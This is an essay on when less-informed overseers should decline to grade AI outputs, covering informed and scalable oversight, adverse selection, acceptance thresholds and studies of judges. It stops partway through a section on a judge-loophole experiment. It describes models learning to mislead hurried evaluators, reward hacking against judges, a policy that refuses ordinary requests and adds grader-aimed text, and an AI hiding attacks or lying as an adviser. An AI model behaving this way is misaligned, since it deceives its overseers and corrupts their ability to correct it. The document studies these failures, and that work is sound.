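# Which questions a less-informed overseer should decline to adjudicate

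## What does an overseer do when it adjudicates, and what else could it do?

An overseer, or judge, is a person or model that grades an AI system's output when the grade has consequences. AI developers rely on these grades during training, where they change how the system behaves, and afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to accept the system's finished work. To adjudicate is to give a verdict that has one of these effects, so reading a chatbot's answer and privately thinking it poor doesn't count.

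Adjudication is a concern mainly when the overseer is no better informed about the subject than the system, which is often the case. An annotator with no legal training may have to grade legal answers, and a programmer may have to approve code after skimming it. On some of these questions, the system can benefit from the overseer's mistakes, and giving a verdict then does more harm than declining to give one.

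### How a verdict takes effect

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule: for any prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible output y. One round of training goes roughly like this. The policy receives a prompt and produces an output. The judge gives the output a grade, R(x, y). The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, the (often billions of) numbers that fix its behaviour. In the simplest version of the method the adjustment is proportional to

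(R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where b is the average grade and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more probable. An output with an above-average grade becomes more likely next time, and an output with a below-average grade becomes less likely. Over many rounds the policy drifts towards whatever the judge grades highly. Nothing in the formula refers to whether y is correct. Correctness gets in only through R, so only as far as the judge can see it.

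In practice, judging often happens in stages. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a model on human opinion, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second model, called the "reward model", learns to predict their choices and then grades new outputs. One annotator's mistaken preference can therefore affect the grades of many outputs that no person ever read.

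The other use of a verdict is approval. A comment under the forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* describes a typical case. A programmer tells an AI to add a feature to a code base. The AI writes the code, tests it in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage) and submits the change for review. The reviewer judges how good the change is and whether it is actively harmful, for instance because it opens a security hole. If the reviewer approves the change, it is added to the code base.

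An overseer that mistakenly approves bad work lets that one piece through, whereas mistakenly rewarding it trains the policy to produce more like it. Approvals can have the same effect if a developer records them and trains on them later.

Measuring how good a judge is requires correct answers from another source, called the ground truth or gold labels. An overseer at work doesn't have these answers, so researchers measure judges in experiments where the experimenter knows something the judge doesn't. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes one such design, taken from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts come in only at the end, to score the result. The paper's first trial used the answer keys of existing tests instead of experts.

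The key number in such measurements is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose a judge sees 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and accepts 76 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. It makes 9 mistakes in 100, so its accuracy is 91 percent, but its false-positive rate is 5 in 20, or 25 percent. The accuracy depends on the mix of right and wrong answers the judge sees, and training changes that mix.

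### Two ways of knowing less

A judge can know less than the system in two quite different ways.

Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant whether the lease allows a dog. The assistant has read all forty pages and wrongly replies that it does, and the tenant sees only the reply. This is an information gap, where the AI has seen facts that the judge (here, the tenant) has not. The tenant can understand a lease and would spot the mistake at once if shown the relevant clause.

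A student might hand a friend a difficult proof and ask if it is correct. The friend can see every line but can't follow the step from line 12 to line 13. This is a skill gap, because both have the same material and one of them reasons about it better. More information won't help the friend, and more time may not either. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of that training method, lists this among the method's fundamental problems, noting that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time.

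Real questions often mix information gaps with skill gaps, and shortage of time blurs the distinction. In one task, Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about a short story of about 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The participants had the story but couldn't finish it in time, so they had to rely on a model to find the relevant parts. In practice that is an information gap, although a judge with more time could close it by reading the whole story. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Handing over a document can close an information gap, while a skill gap calls for a better judge or a way to break the problem into pieces that the existing judge can handle.

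### The options

The reviewer of the AI's code change can simply read it and decide. The reviewer can also get help by asking another model to look for faults or by questioning the AI that wrote the change. Bowman and colleagues list several ways of getting such help. The simplest is conversation, in which people probe the model for inconsistencies or compare several of its answers to the same query. A more elaborate one is debate, in which two sides argue for and against an answer in front of a judge. With any of these methods, the reviewer still makes the decision, and the help may come from a system the reviewer has no particular reason to trust.

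The reviewer can also route the question, which means having it settled another way. One way is a mechanical check, such as running the test suite or having a proof checker verify a property of the code. Another is to ask an expert, here a security engineer. A third is to wait for a later outcome, for example by running the change on a small, unimportant system for some months and seeing what breaks. When an overseer routes a question, the verdict comes from a source other than the overseer.

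The remaining option is to decline and leave it there. No grade goes into training, and no approval goes on the record.

An overseer declines to adjudicate because of the limits of its own knowledge. This differs from a model's saying "I don't know", which is an answer about the model's knowledge that the overseer can grade like any other. A model may be certain, and right, about something the overseer has no means of assessing. In a worse case, the model's confident answers stand up to human scrutiny although the model knows they are wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly does harm its developer didn't intend. Such a model won't volunteer its ignorance, because it isn't ignorant, so if either is going to hold back, it has to be the overseer.

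Declining also differs from giving a bad grade. An overseer who gives a bad grade is claiming that the output is poor, and training then makes that output less likely. Declining involves no such claim. The difference is harder to see with approvals, since code that nobody approves stays out of the product just as rejected code does. But everyone downstream will take a rejection to mean that a competent person found something wrong, which is false if the reviewer merely couldn't follow the code.

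Every alternative to judging has drawbacks. Experts are few, tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and outcomes can take years. Declining can also mean losing useful work. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they make refusal a rule, they give up many things the AI could do for them.

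### Informed oversight

In blog posts from 2016 on, Christiano called the problem informed oversight and asked what an overseer must know to reward an agent safely. He began with a case that looks easy, in which the overseer is smarter than the agent, and argued that even this can go wrong.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a short encyclopedia entry, states the problem formally. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A. B cares about some quantity U. A produces an output y and receives the reward B(y), which is B's estimate of U(y). When does A, by chasing reward, also do its best for U? It does if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate relative to A. Roughly, this means that A cannot use anything it knows to predict which way B's estimate will be off:

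E[B(y) | what A knows] = E[U(y) | what A knows], for every y that A could produce.

If that holds, the output with the highest expected grade also has the highest expected value, and B can safely reward A. If it doesn't, A can see where the grade and the value differ.

In Christiano's example, B asks A for an original picture, and A copies an existing painting with some changes. A had to look at only one painting to make the copy, but B would have to compare it with every existing painting to detect the copying. In an invented scoring, a copy is worth 0, and A's honest but slightly clumsy attempt is worth 0.6, which is the grade B gives it. The copy looks splendid and B can't find a source, so B thinks it is probably original and grades it 0.8. That may be a reasonable estimate given what B has seen, but A knows the true value is 0, and the copy gets a higher grade than the honest attempt.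 B's greater intelligence doesn't help much, because A is especially well informed about how it produced the output.

The natural remedy is to let B watch A work. If A looked up a particular painting, B can check which one. But if A memorised the painting during training, the knowledge is somewhere in its parameters and B has no lookup to observe. Christiano also considered training A to explain itself, for instance by pointing out similarities between its picture and older ones. But A would then have two conflicting aims, since a helpful explanation will sometimes lower the grade.

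Christiano's later example is closer to a skill gap than to the information gap in the painting example. An AI defends a computer network, and its owner rewards it when there seems to have been no attack. The owner may be able to observe every bit that crosses the network and still not understand what the traffic does, so the AI can earn its reward by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack. The overseer therefore needs more than access to everything the agent sees. In Christiano's formulation, it has to be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is, which is a very demanding standard.

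A reader asked Christiano whether the overseer could simply give a low grade to anything it doesn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer that marks them all down will end up with a much less useful agent. He also replied that any real action has many consequences we understand and many we don't, and that the overseer can't rule out consequences it hasn't thought of. The second reply seems more troublesome for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by declining to judge, because a rule of "judge only what you understand" then needs a further test of what counts as understanding.

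### Scalable oversight

Most later work on the subject goes by another name, scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano co-wrote, used the term for the problem of training an agent when there is too little time to evaluate all its work carefully. In its example, the owner of an office-cleaning robot wants to reward results that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. The owner therefore relies on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can pass by hiding the mess under the rug. One proposal was to grade only a small fraction of episodes, carefully, and have the agent learn from the rest without seeing a reward. In one variant, the agent requests grades for the episodes where they would teach it most. Withholding grades was thus an ordinary part of the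 programme from early on, but the reason was to save time, and *Concrete Problems* assumed that the careful grades would be right.

That assumption weakened as models improved. Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs, including systems that mislead us on purpose. They count labels, reward signals and critiques as supervision. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) asks how to give accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, expect the difficulty to grow with the gap in capability between system and overseer. Their approach, amplified oversight, therefore uses AI to help with the judging.

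There is some disagreement about how much of this is new. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the central case is still a problem of cost. It says people could eventually understand almost any single action of an early transformative AI if they spent enough on it, but the AI takes so many actions that each gets only a small share of the budget. The post also distinguishes between two problems, since the overseer may produce too few verdicts for the money or produce them too late to be useful. By contrast, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* claims that some examples are too hard for people even when they have all the time and information they could want.

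Both are probably right about some questions, and an overseer needs to know which kind it has. If a question just takes a lot of work to judge, the overseer should spend the time to examine it properly, or skip it and grade something that takes less. If the question is beyond the overseer, extra hours may only produce a more confident mistake. The two kinds can look alike to the overseer, and a well-made wrong answer may not seem difficult to judge at all. The overseer has no ground truth to consult and, on Christiano's argument, no given line between what it understands and what it doesn't. What signs can it use to recognize, before judging, that nobody should use its verdict?

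## Why can a weak judgment be worse than none?

All judges make mistakes, but most are still useful. Mistakes do the most damage when the answers that reach a judge are the ones it tends to misjudge. Economists have studied this situation since 1970, starting with the market for used cars.

### Used cars

Someone who has driven a car for a year has a better idea than a buyer of whether it is reliable. George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how this affects trade ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Because buyers can't tell good cars from lemons, both sell at the same price, which attracts the owners of lemons rather than the owners of good cars.

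*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, reduces the argument to two qualities of car. Suppose, with invented prices, that half of all cars are good and half are lemons. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, and a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. A buyer who knows only this will pay at most the average, $7,000. No owner of a good car sells at that price, so every car on offer is a lemon. Anyone who pays $7,000 gets a car worth $4,000, because the buyer's average includes good cars that are not for sale.

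With many grades of car, trade can stop altogether. In Akerlof's example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. The average car on offer has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. At every other price, the average car on offer is also worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold.

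Akerlof took the name for this, adverse selection, from insurance. Older people find it hard to buy medical cover because, as the premium rises, healthy people drop out and the insurer is left with customers who expect to claim. The insurer may do best to offer no policy at all. That also does harm, and Akerlof included the loss of honest trade in the harm done by dishonest sellers.

### From sellers to models

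In oversight, the judge is in the buyer's position and the AI system in the seller's, with the output as the car and the grade as the price. Two outputs that look the same to the judge get the same grade, even if the system has the information to tell them apart. The system also chooses which outputs the judge sees. A judge's record on ordinary answers may therefore be accurate but a poor guide to the answers the system submits, just as the average quality of cars on the road may be a poor guide to the cars for sale. In Christiano's painting example, the copied picture received a higher grade than the honest attempt, so an agent that pursues grades will submit copies.

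Unlike a dishonest car seller, a model need not know that its answer is wrong or intend to pass it off as right. Training favours wrong but convincing outputs if the judge grades them highly, whether or not the model has any notion of a judge. A developer can produce the same effect without training by drawing several answers from a model and keeping one that passes a check.

Training differs from the used-car market in two smaller ways. The owner of a good car keeps it when the price is too low, whereas right answers disappear from a model's output only because answers with higher grades replace them. Car buyers can also protect themselves by offering less, but a judge achieves nothing by lowering every grade by the same amount, since training compares each grade with the average, which falls too.

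Here "adverse selection" means any process that favours outputs because the judge can't fault them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the term only for ignorance about an agent's abilities or character before one delegates a task to it. It calls ignorance about what the agent then does "moral hazard", another insurance term. By those definitions, an AI that learns to hide its errors is closer to a case of moral hazard.

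Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and professional licences among the ways markets have got round the problem. A guarantee works because the seller pays if the car breaks down. It is less clear what penalty could play that role for an AI system. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on agents that act very fast, at large scale and for reasons people can't interpret. If he is right, the overseer still has to decide whether to adjudicate at all, much as a buyer decides whether to buy.

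### When accepting pays

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. The judge accepts right answers at a rate s and wrong answers at a rate f (the false-positive rate). Accepting a right answer brings a gain G, and accepting a wrong one brings a loss L. An unaccepted answer brings neither.

Over many such questions, a share p·s end with the judge accepting a right answer, and a share (1 − p)·f end with it accepting a wrong one. Following the judge is therefore worth, per question,

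p·s·G − (1 − p)·f·L

Declining is worth 0. Following the judge beats declining only if

s/f > (1 − p)·L / (p·G)

Acting on a judge's acceptance helps only if the judge's acceptance ratio, the number of times likelier it is to accept a right answer than a wrong one, is above a threshold that depends on the question and the stakes. Take a judge with a ratio of 4. If the AI is right half the time and an error does as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 1, and the judge is well above it. If the AI is right one time in ten and the stakes are the same, the threshold is 9, and the judge is well below it. The judge is also below the threshold if the AI is right half the time but an error does five times as much harm as a success does good, because the threshold is then 5.

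The rule can also refer to the chance q that an accepted answer is right:

q = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Accepting is then worthwhile only if q is above L/(G + L), which is one half when G and L are equal. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same q as a ceiling for systems that draw many answers to a question and submit one that a checker accepts. If every draw has the same independent chance of being right, more draws raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that the accepted answer is right.

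The second form of the rule dates back at least to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), in which Chow asked when a pattern-recognition system, such as a machine that reads printed letters, should refuse to classify what it sees. Under Chow's rule, the machine estimates the probability of each possible letter and rejects the case if the highest probability is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. If a correct reading gains G, an error loses L and a rejection scores zero, the threshold is L/(G + L). Raising the threshold prevents errors, but it also rejects some letters the machine would have read correctly.

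Chow's rule requires correct probabilities. These may be available for a machine that reads printed letters, because the letters don't change with the engineer's choice of threshold. But an AI's outputs can change in response to what the judge accepts, which changes both p and f, so a threshold that used to be correct may no longer be.

Scoring a declined judgment as 0 also assumes that an unapproved answer goes unused. Declining isn't safe if the AI's action can go ahead without approval. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) models an AI that privately knows the quality of the action it proposes. Tong finds a range of cases where the AI knows the action is harmful and a shutdown would help, but the human trusts her prior beliefs and doesn't step in.

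The opposite case occurs when a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer. Iyengar gives an example from a benchmark of real software bugs. An AI agent working without a checker fixed 32.5 percent of them in a single attempt. When a model checked each fix and discarded the doubtful ones, the figure fell to 25.1 percent, because the checker threw out correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. The benchmark scores a wrong fix the same as a missing one, so L is 0 and discarding fixes could only lower the score. The same checker might well be worth using in a product where a bad fix does damage.

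Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. Near the threshold between these choices, two workers whose ability to check differs only slightly can make opposite choices. An employer that bears more of the losses from errors may then be worse off for having provided the AI, even though every worker chose rationally.

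### A worked example

In an invented example of the rule, a judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, and G and L are both 1.

At p = 0.5, a hundred questions give 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The judge accepts 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 80 percent of the time. On harder questions, where p = 0.1, a hundred questions give 10 right answers and 90 wrong ones. The judge accepts the same share of each as before, 8 right and 18 wrong, so an accepted answer is right only 31 percent of the time.

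Suppose p is 0.5 again, but on the questions where the AI has no right answer, it can make up ten different wrong ones, try each on the judge, and submit one that passes. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so f is now 0.89. The judge still accepts 40 right answers, but also about 45 wrong ones. An accepted answer is right 47 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for answers before judging.

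If right answers also get ten tries, instead of only wrong ones, almost every right answer eventually passes, and s rises to nearly 1. An accepted answer is then right 53 percent of the time, a slight improvement on 50 percent that has little practical value.

| Case | p | s | f | s/f | Ratio needed | Accepted answers that are right | Net gain per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
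| One try each | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 80% | +30 |
| One try each, hard questions | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 9 | 31% | −10 |
| Ten tries for wrong answers only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.9 | 1 | 47% | −5 |
| Ten tries for both | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 1 | 53% | +5 |

The example depends on three assumptions. The first is that on each question, the AI has only right answers or only wrong ones. If it has a mixture in the same proportions on every question, Iyengar's result applies and extra tries don't change q. The second is that the AI learns, or can predict, which attempts pass. The third is that the judge's mistakes on the ten wrong answers are independent. If the judge accepts every wrong answer on one question in five and rejects them all on the rest, f stays at 0.2 even with ten tries. Real judges probably fall between these extremes.

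A stricter judge takes more tries to fool, but only a judge that never accepts a wrong answer is immune to repeated tries. If the chance f of accepting any one wrong answer is 0.01, the chance of accepting at least one is about 0.10 after ten independent wrong tries and 0.63 after a hundred.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured something similar on mathematics problems. They drew repeated attempts from a model, passed them to an automatic checker, and sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure. Human experts then re-examined a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28 percent of the accepted solutions wrong where two attempts had been enough, 35 percent where it took three or four, and 49 percent where it took five to eight. Two language models given the same task found far fewer errors, at most 24 percent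 even in the last group.

The cause here is mostly the one in the second row of the table. A problem that needs many attempts is usually hard, so p is low and the eventual pass is more likely to be a mistake. Repeated attempts were enough to produce a wrong pass, even though no one was trying to fool the checker.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, penalized such mistakes. They gave models up to 200 attempts at short programming tasks and submitted the first program that passed a basic set of tests. A more thorough set determined whether that program was correct. A correct program scored 1, a faulty one lost between 0 and 8 points, and a task with no passing program scored 0. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For some weak models, it was zero once the penalty for a faulty program exceeded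 the reward for a correct one. An overseer in that position should decline the whole class of tasks, even though its tests catch many bad programs.

### Agreement on average

Developers often validate a judge by checking how well its scores correlate with trusted ones. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether a good correlation means the judge chooses well between answers. The experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, with four reasonable answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scored answer to each prompt was selected. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. Yet the judge captured only 21 percent of the possible gain over random choice, where 100 percent means picking the best answer every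 time.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from everyone and others get poor ones, so a judge whose scores reflect this will agree with the reference scores even if it can't distinguish between four answers to the same prompt. Within a single prompt, the correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about twenty different scores, so it gave tied scores to two-thirds of the pairs it had to separate.

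This evidence is weaker than it may first appear. The judge did better than chance, so its verdict was poor but not worse than none. GPT-5.2 did much better, capturing 69 percent of the gain on a smaller sample. Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each alone, raised its share of the gain from 21 to 61 percent on a set of matched pairs, though direct comparison didn't help in a stricter four-way test with a fixed budget. Landesberg also ran no training, and the four answers came from models that weren't optimising against the judge. The experiment does establish that a respectable average can hide a weak ability to choose between answers, which selection and training both depend on.

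### An adviser who agrees with all the data

Checking an AI's advice against facts the overseer already has can give a cautious overseer little protection, as Fudenberg and Liang (2025) show in *Friend or Foe*. Their decision maker, called the designer, knows that a risky treatment helps 40 percent of patients and fails for the other 60 percent. The designer scores 1 for treating a patient who benefits, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. With no further information, the designer treats nobody and scores 0.

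The designer then shows an AI a further fact about each patient, such as whether they have a blood marker found in 40 percent of patients, and asks how the marker relates to the treatment. Suppose the treatment helps exactly the patients who have the marker. An honest AI reports this, so the designer treats those 40 patients in every hundred and averages 0.4.

A hostile AI reports that the treatment helps none of the patients with the marker and two-thirds of those without it. That would be 40 of the 60 patients without the marker, which is consistent with everything the designer knows. The designer therefore treats those 60 patients, helps none of them, and averages −0.6. A check against the known data accepts both the honest report and the false one, so its acceptance ratio is 1.

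Since the designer can't tell the two reports apart, Fudenberg and Liang have the designer limit how many patients the AI can affect. Suppose the marker picks out slightly fewer than 20 patients in a hundred. The AI might claim that the treatment suits the other 80 or so. But the designer knows that only 40 patients benefit in total, which is less than half of that larger group, so no believable report can persuade the designer to treat them all. The AI can therefore harm at most 20 patients in a hundred if it is hostile, and help at most 20 if it is honest.

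With these payoffs, full access is best when the chance that the AI is hostile is below a third, and limited access is best when it is between a third and a half. Above a half, the designer should ignore the AI.

When there are several groups of patients, the designer limits the AI one group at a time. Fudenberg and Liang describe a hospital where 65 percent of one group and 52 percent of another need treatment. As the designer gives more weight to the worst case, it first limits the AI in the 65 percent group, where limited access still covers 30 percent of the patients. It keeps full access longer in the 52 percent group, where limited access would cover only 4 percent and give up nearly all the benefit. Fudenberg and Liang's formulas put the first switch at a 12.5 percent chance of hostility and the second at about 48 percent. At 50 percent, the designer stops relying on the AI in every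 group at once.

The model assumes that the AI is either perfectly helpful or perfectly hostile. No real system is, so the exact thresholds have little practical use. The undetectable lie is a more general problem, because any adviser that knows which patients benefit could tell one. The remedy is also instructive, because the designer limits in advance how many cases a report can affect and so never has to decide whether a particular report is true.

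### Doesn't a judge who is usually right have to help?

A natural objection is that a judge who is right more often than not knows something, which must be better than knowing nothing.

On the hard questions in the worked example, the judge gives the correct verdict on 80 percent of answers, and its approval raises the chance that an answer is right from 10 to 31 percent. That information would help in deciding which answers to send to an expert. However, more than two-thirds of the answers the judge approves are still wrong, so the objection is mistaken in treating its approval as enough reason to accept an answer.

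With ten wrong tries, the judge still grades about 80 percent of individual answers correctly, but the AI submits only one answer per question, chosen because it passed. Counted by question, the judge is right only 45 percent of the time, and a rejected answer is more likely to be right (65 percent) than an accepted one (47 percent). Someone who knew exactly how the AI had chosen its answers could do better by trusting the rejected ones. Extra information can't hurt a person who understands where it came from and is free to ignore it. But a training algorithm uses the grade without adjusting for how the answer was chosen, and so does a manager who has read only that the judge scored 80 percent in testing.

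The assumption that s and f depend only on the judge therefore fails, because they also depend on whatever produces the answers. Iyengar compared 17 models on short programming tasks, using the same fixed tests for each. The tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass are more often faulty when they come from weaker models. Both findings can be true because a stronger model also has a higher p, which can more than make up for its higher f. On a question where the stronger model is no more likely to be right, only the higher f remains, and the same tests deserve less trust than they did with the weaker model.

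Adding more judges doesn't reliably fix this. A majority vote improves on a single verdict only if it raises the acceptance ratio, which depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges. On graduate-level science questions, moving from one verdict to a majority of nine verdicts from these judges cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of right ones. On competition mathematics, it raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5 percent and of right ones by under 3 percent, so the ratio fell. A third of the wrong mathematics answers had fooled at least six of the eight judges, and on such answers a larger panel mostly increases confidence in the wrong verdict.

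## Do trained models exploit the questions their judge gets wrong?

In the worked example, an AI tried ten wrong answers on a judge and submitted one that passed. Ordinary training involves no such deliberate search, so we need experiments to show whether a policy still learns to give wrong answers that its judge accepts, and on which questions.

### Three minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the test with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, and another to write programs for difficult coding problems from the APPS benchmark. Both datasets have answer keys, which the evaluators never saw. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it, and an evaluator who could consult the passage had three minutes to decide which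 answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the program. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues used automatic graders during training because having people grade every output would have cost too much. They rewarded one reading model using a model of how people had judged similar arguments, and another using a model of people's votes on Chatbot Arena. They rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

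| Source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved of the model's work more often, but it was hardly more correct. The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming (the paper's summary writes these as percentages). Relative to the starting rates, both are increases of about 60 percent. Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it failed.

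In the first row, the evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time after training. Picking one of the two answers at random would be wrong only half the time, so their verdicts on those questions were worse than no verdict at all.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The model's outputs had changed in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual checks. Its arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory and came with more plausible invented evidence. Its wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their tests, which the programs passed.

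The programming reward in the third row copied the evaluators' own habits, so a model trained on it could be expected to fool them. But the Chatbot Arena reward came from strangers voting on unrelated conversations, and it raised the false-positive rate by almost as much as the reward built for the task. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem, not training itself.

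The models showed no clear sign of intending to deceive. In earlier work, a detector that reads a model's internal activity found deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly, but a similar detector did little better than chance here. That failure is weak evidence about the models' intentions, but it means developers can't rely on such a detector to catch errors of this kind.

The experiment used models of about 7 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and it didn't vary the evaluators' skill or time. Evaluators given half an hour per passage would probably avoid many of the reading mistakes. The result therefore applies most directly to people judging in a hurry, as paid annotators often do.

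### Replacing the people with a better judge

If the problem is that human judges are hurried, a developer might instead use a model that reasons at length before grading. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using open-ended requests that have no answer key. In place of ground truth, they used scores from a fairly strong model, gpt-oss-120b, which they called the gold-standard judge. It scored many answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller models to imitate those scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. They then trained policies against the small judges and had the gold-standard judge score the policies' answers.

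Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges soon received nearly perfect scores from them. The gold judge's scores for the same policies rose and then fell, a typical sign of reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting faults in the grading instead of doing the task). Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

Policies trained against the reasoning judges seemed to do much better. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then climbed steeply. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B was refusing ordinary requests and adding text, aimed at the grader, that made the refusal look like the right response. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to describe this behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect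 it.

The same outputs also deceived a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as its judge, this small policy scored about 90 percent, ahead of several much stronger models. Policies trained from two other base models scored much lower there, so not every policy learns a deception that works this well on other judges.

The small judges' agreement with the gold judge did little to predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, one non-reasoning judge scored 89.7 with a scoring guide, and the better of the two main reasoning judges scored 89.3. Yet policies trained against the first did badly with the gold judge, while policies trained against the second did very well. Reasoning judges that had not been trained on the gold judge's written reasoning gave results like those of the non-reasoning judges.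 A plausible explanation is that a judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning copies its weaknesses along with its strengths, so answers that fool the small judge also fool the gold judge.

The experiment has no answer key or human graders, so it doesn't show how good the policies' work was at each stage. But a person can easily see that a refusal isn't the essay the user asked for. Errors were harder for the evaluators in the reading task to spot, because the wrong answers looked like right ones. The mistakes a policy learns to exploit evidently depend on the judge.

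### Which mistake a policy finds first

Judges also have faults that no policy exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which fault a policy would exploit first. Their judges were language models that accepted or rejected an answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with the correct answer. The judges did this well when the policy made a real attempt, but most also accepted certain texts that contained no mathematics. Lyu and colleagues tracked fourteen patterns of such text.

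A fault can only affect training if the policy produces the pattern and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates and call the result exposure:

exposure = (rate at which the starting policy produces the pattern) × (judge's false-positive rate on it)

Each training step used 256 answers, so multiplying this product by 256 gives the expected number of accepted fakes per step at the start of training. For example, if the policy produces a hypothetical pattern in 4 percent of its answers and the judge accepts it half the time, about 5 fakes are accepted per step. If the policy produces a second pattern in 0.5 percent of its answers and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, about 1 is accepted. The judge is worse at catching the second pattern, but the policy will probably exploit the first one sooner.

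Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy model. It produced the patterns unprompted only 19 times in about 175,000 answers, so they mixed examples of the patterns into an earlier stage of training. They used three doses and rotated them so that a pattern's frequency was unrelated to how readily the judges accepted it. The main experiment had 36 training runs, three of them without planted examples, against seven judges. A run counted as exploitation if the share of test answers that showed a pattern, were wrong and were accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed up at the next test.

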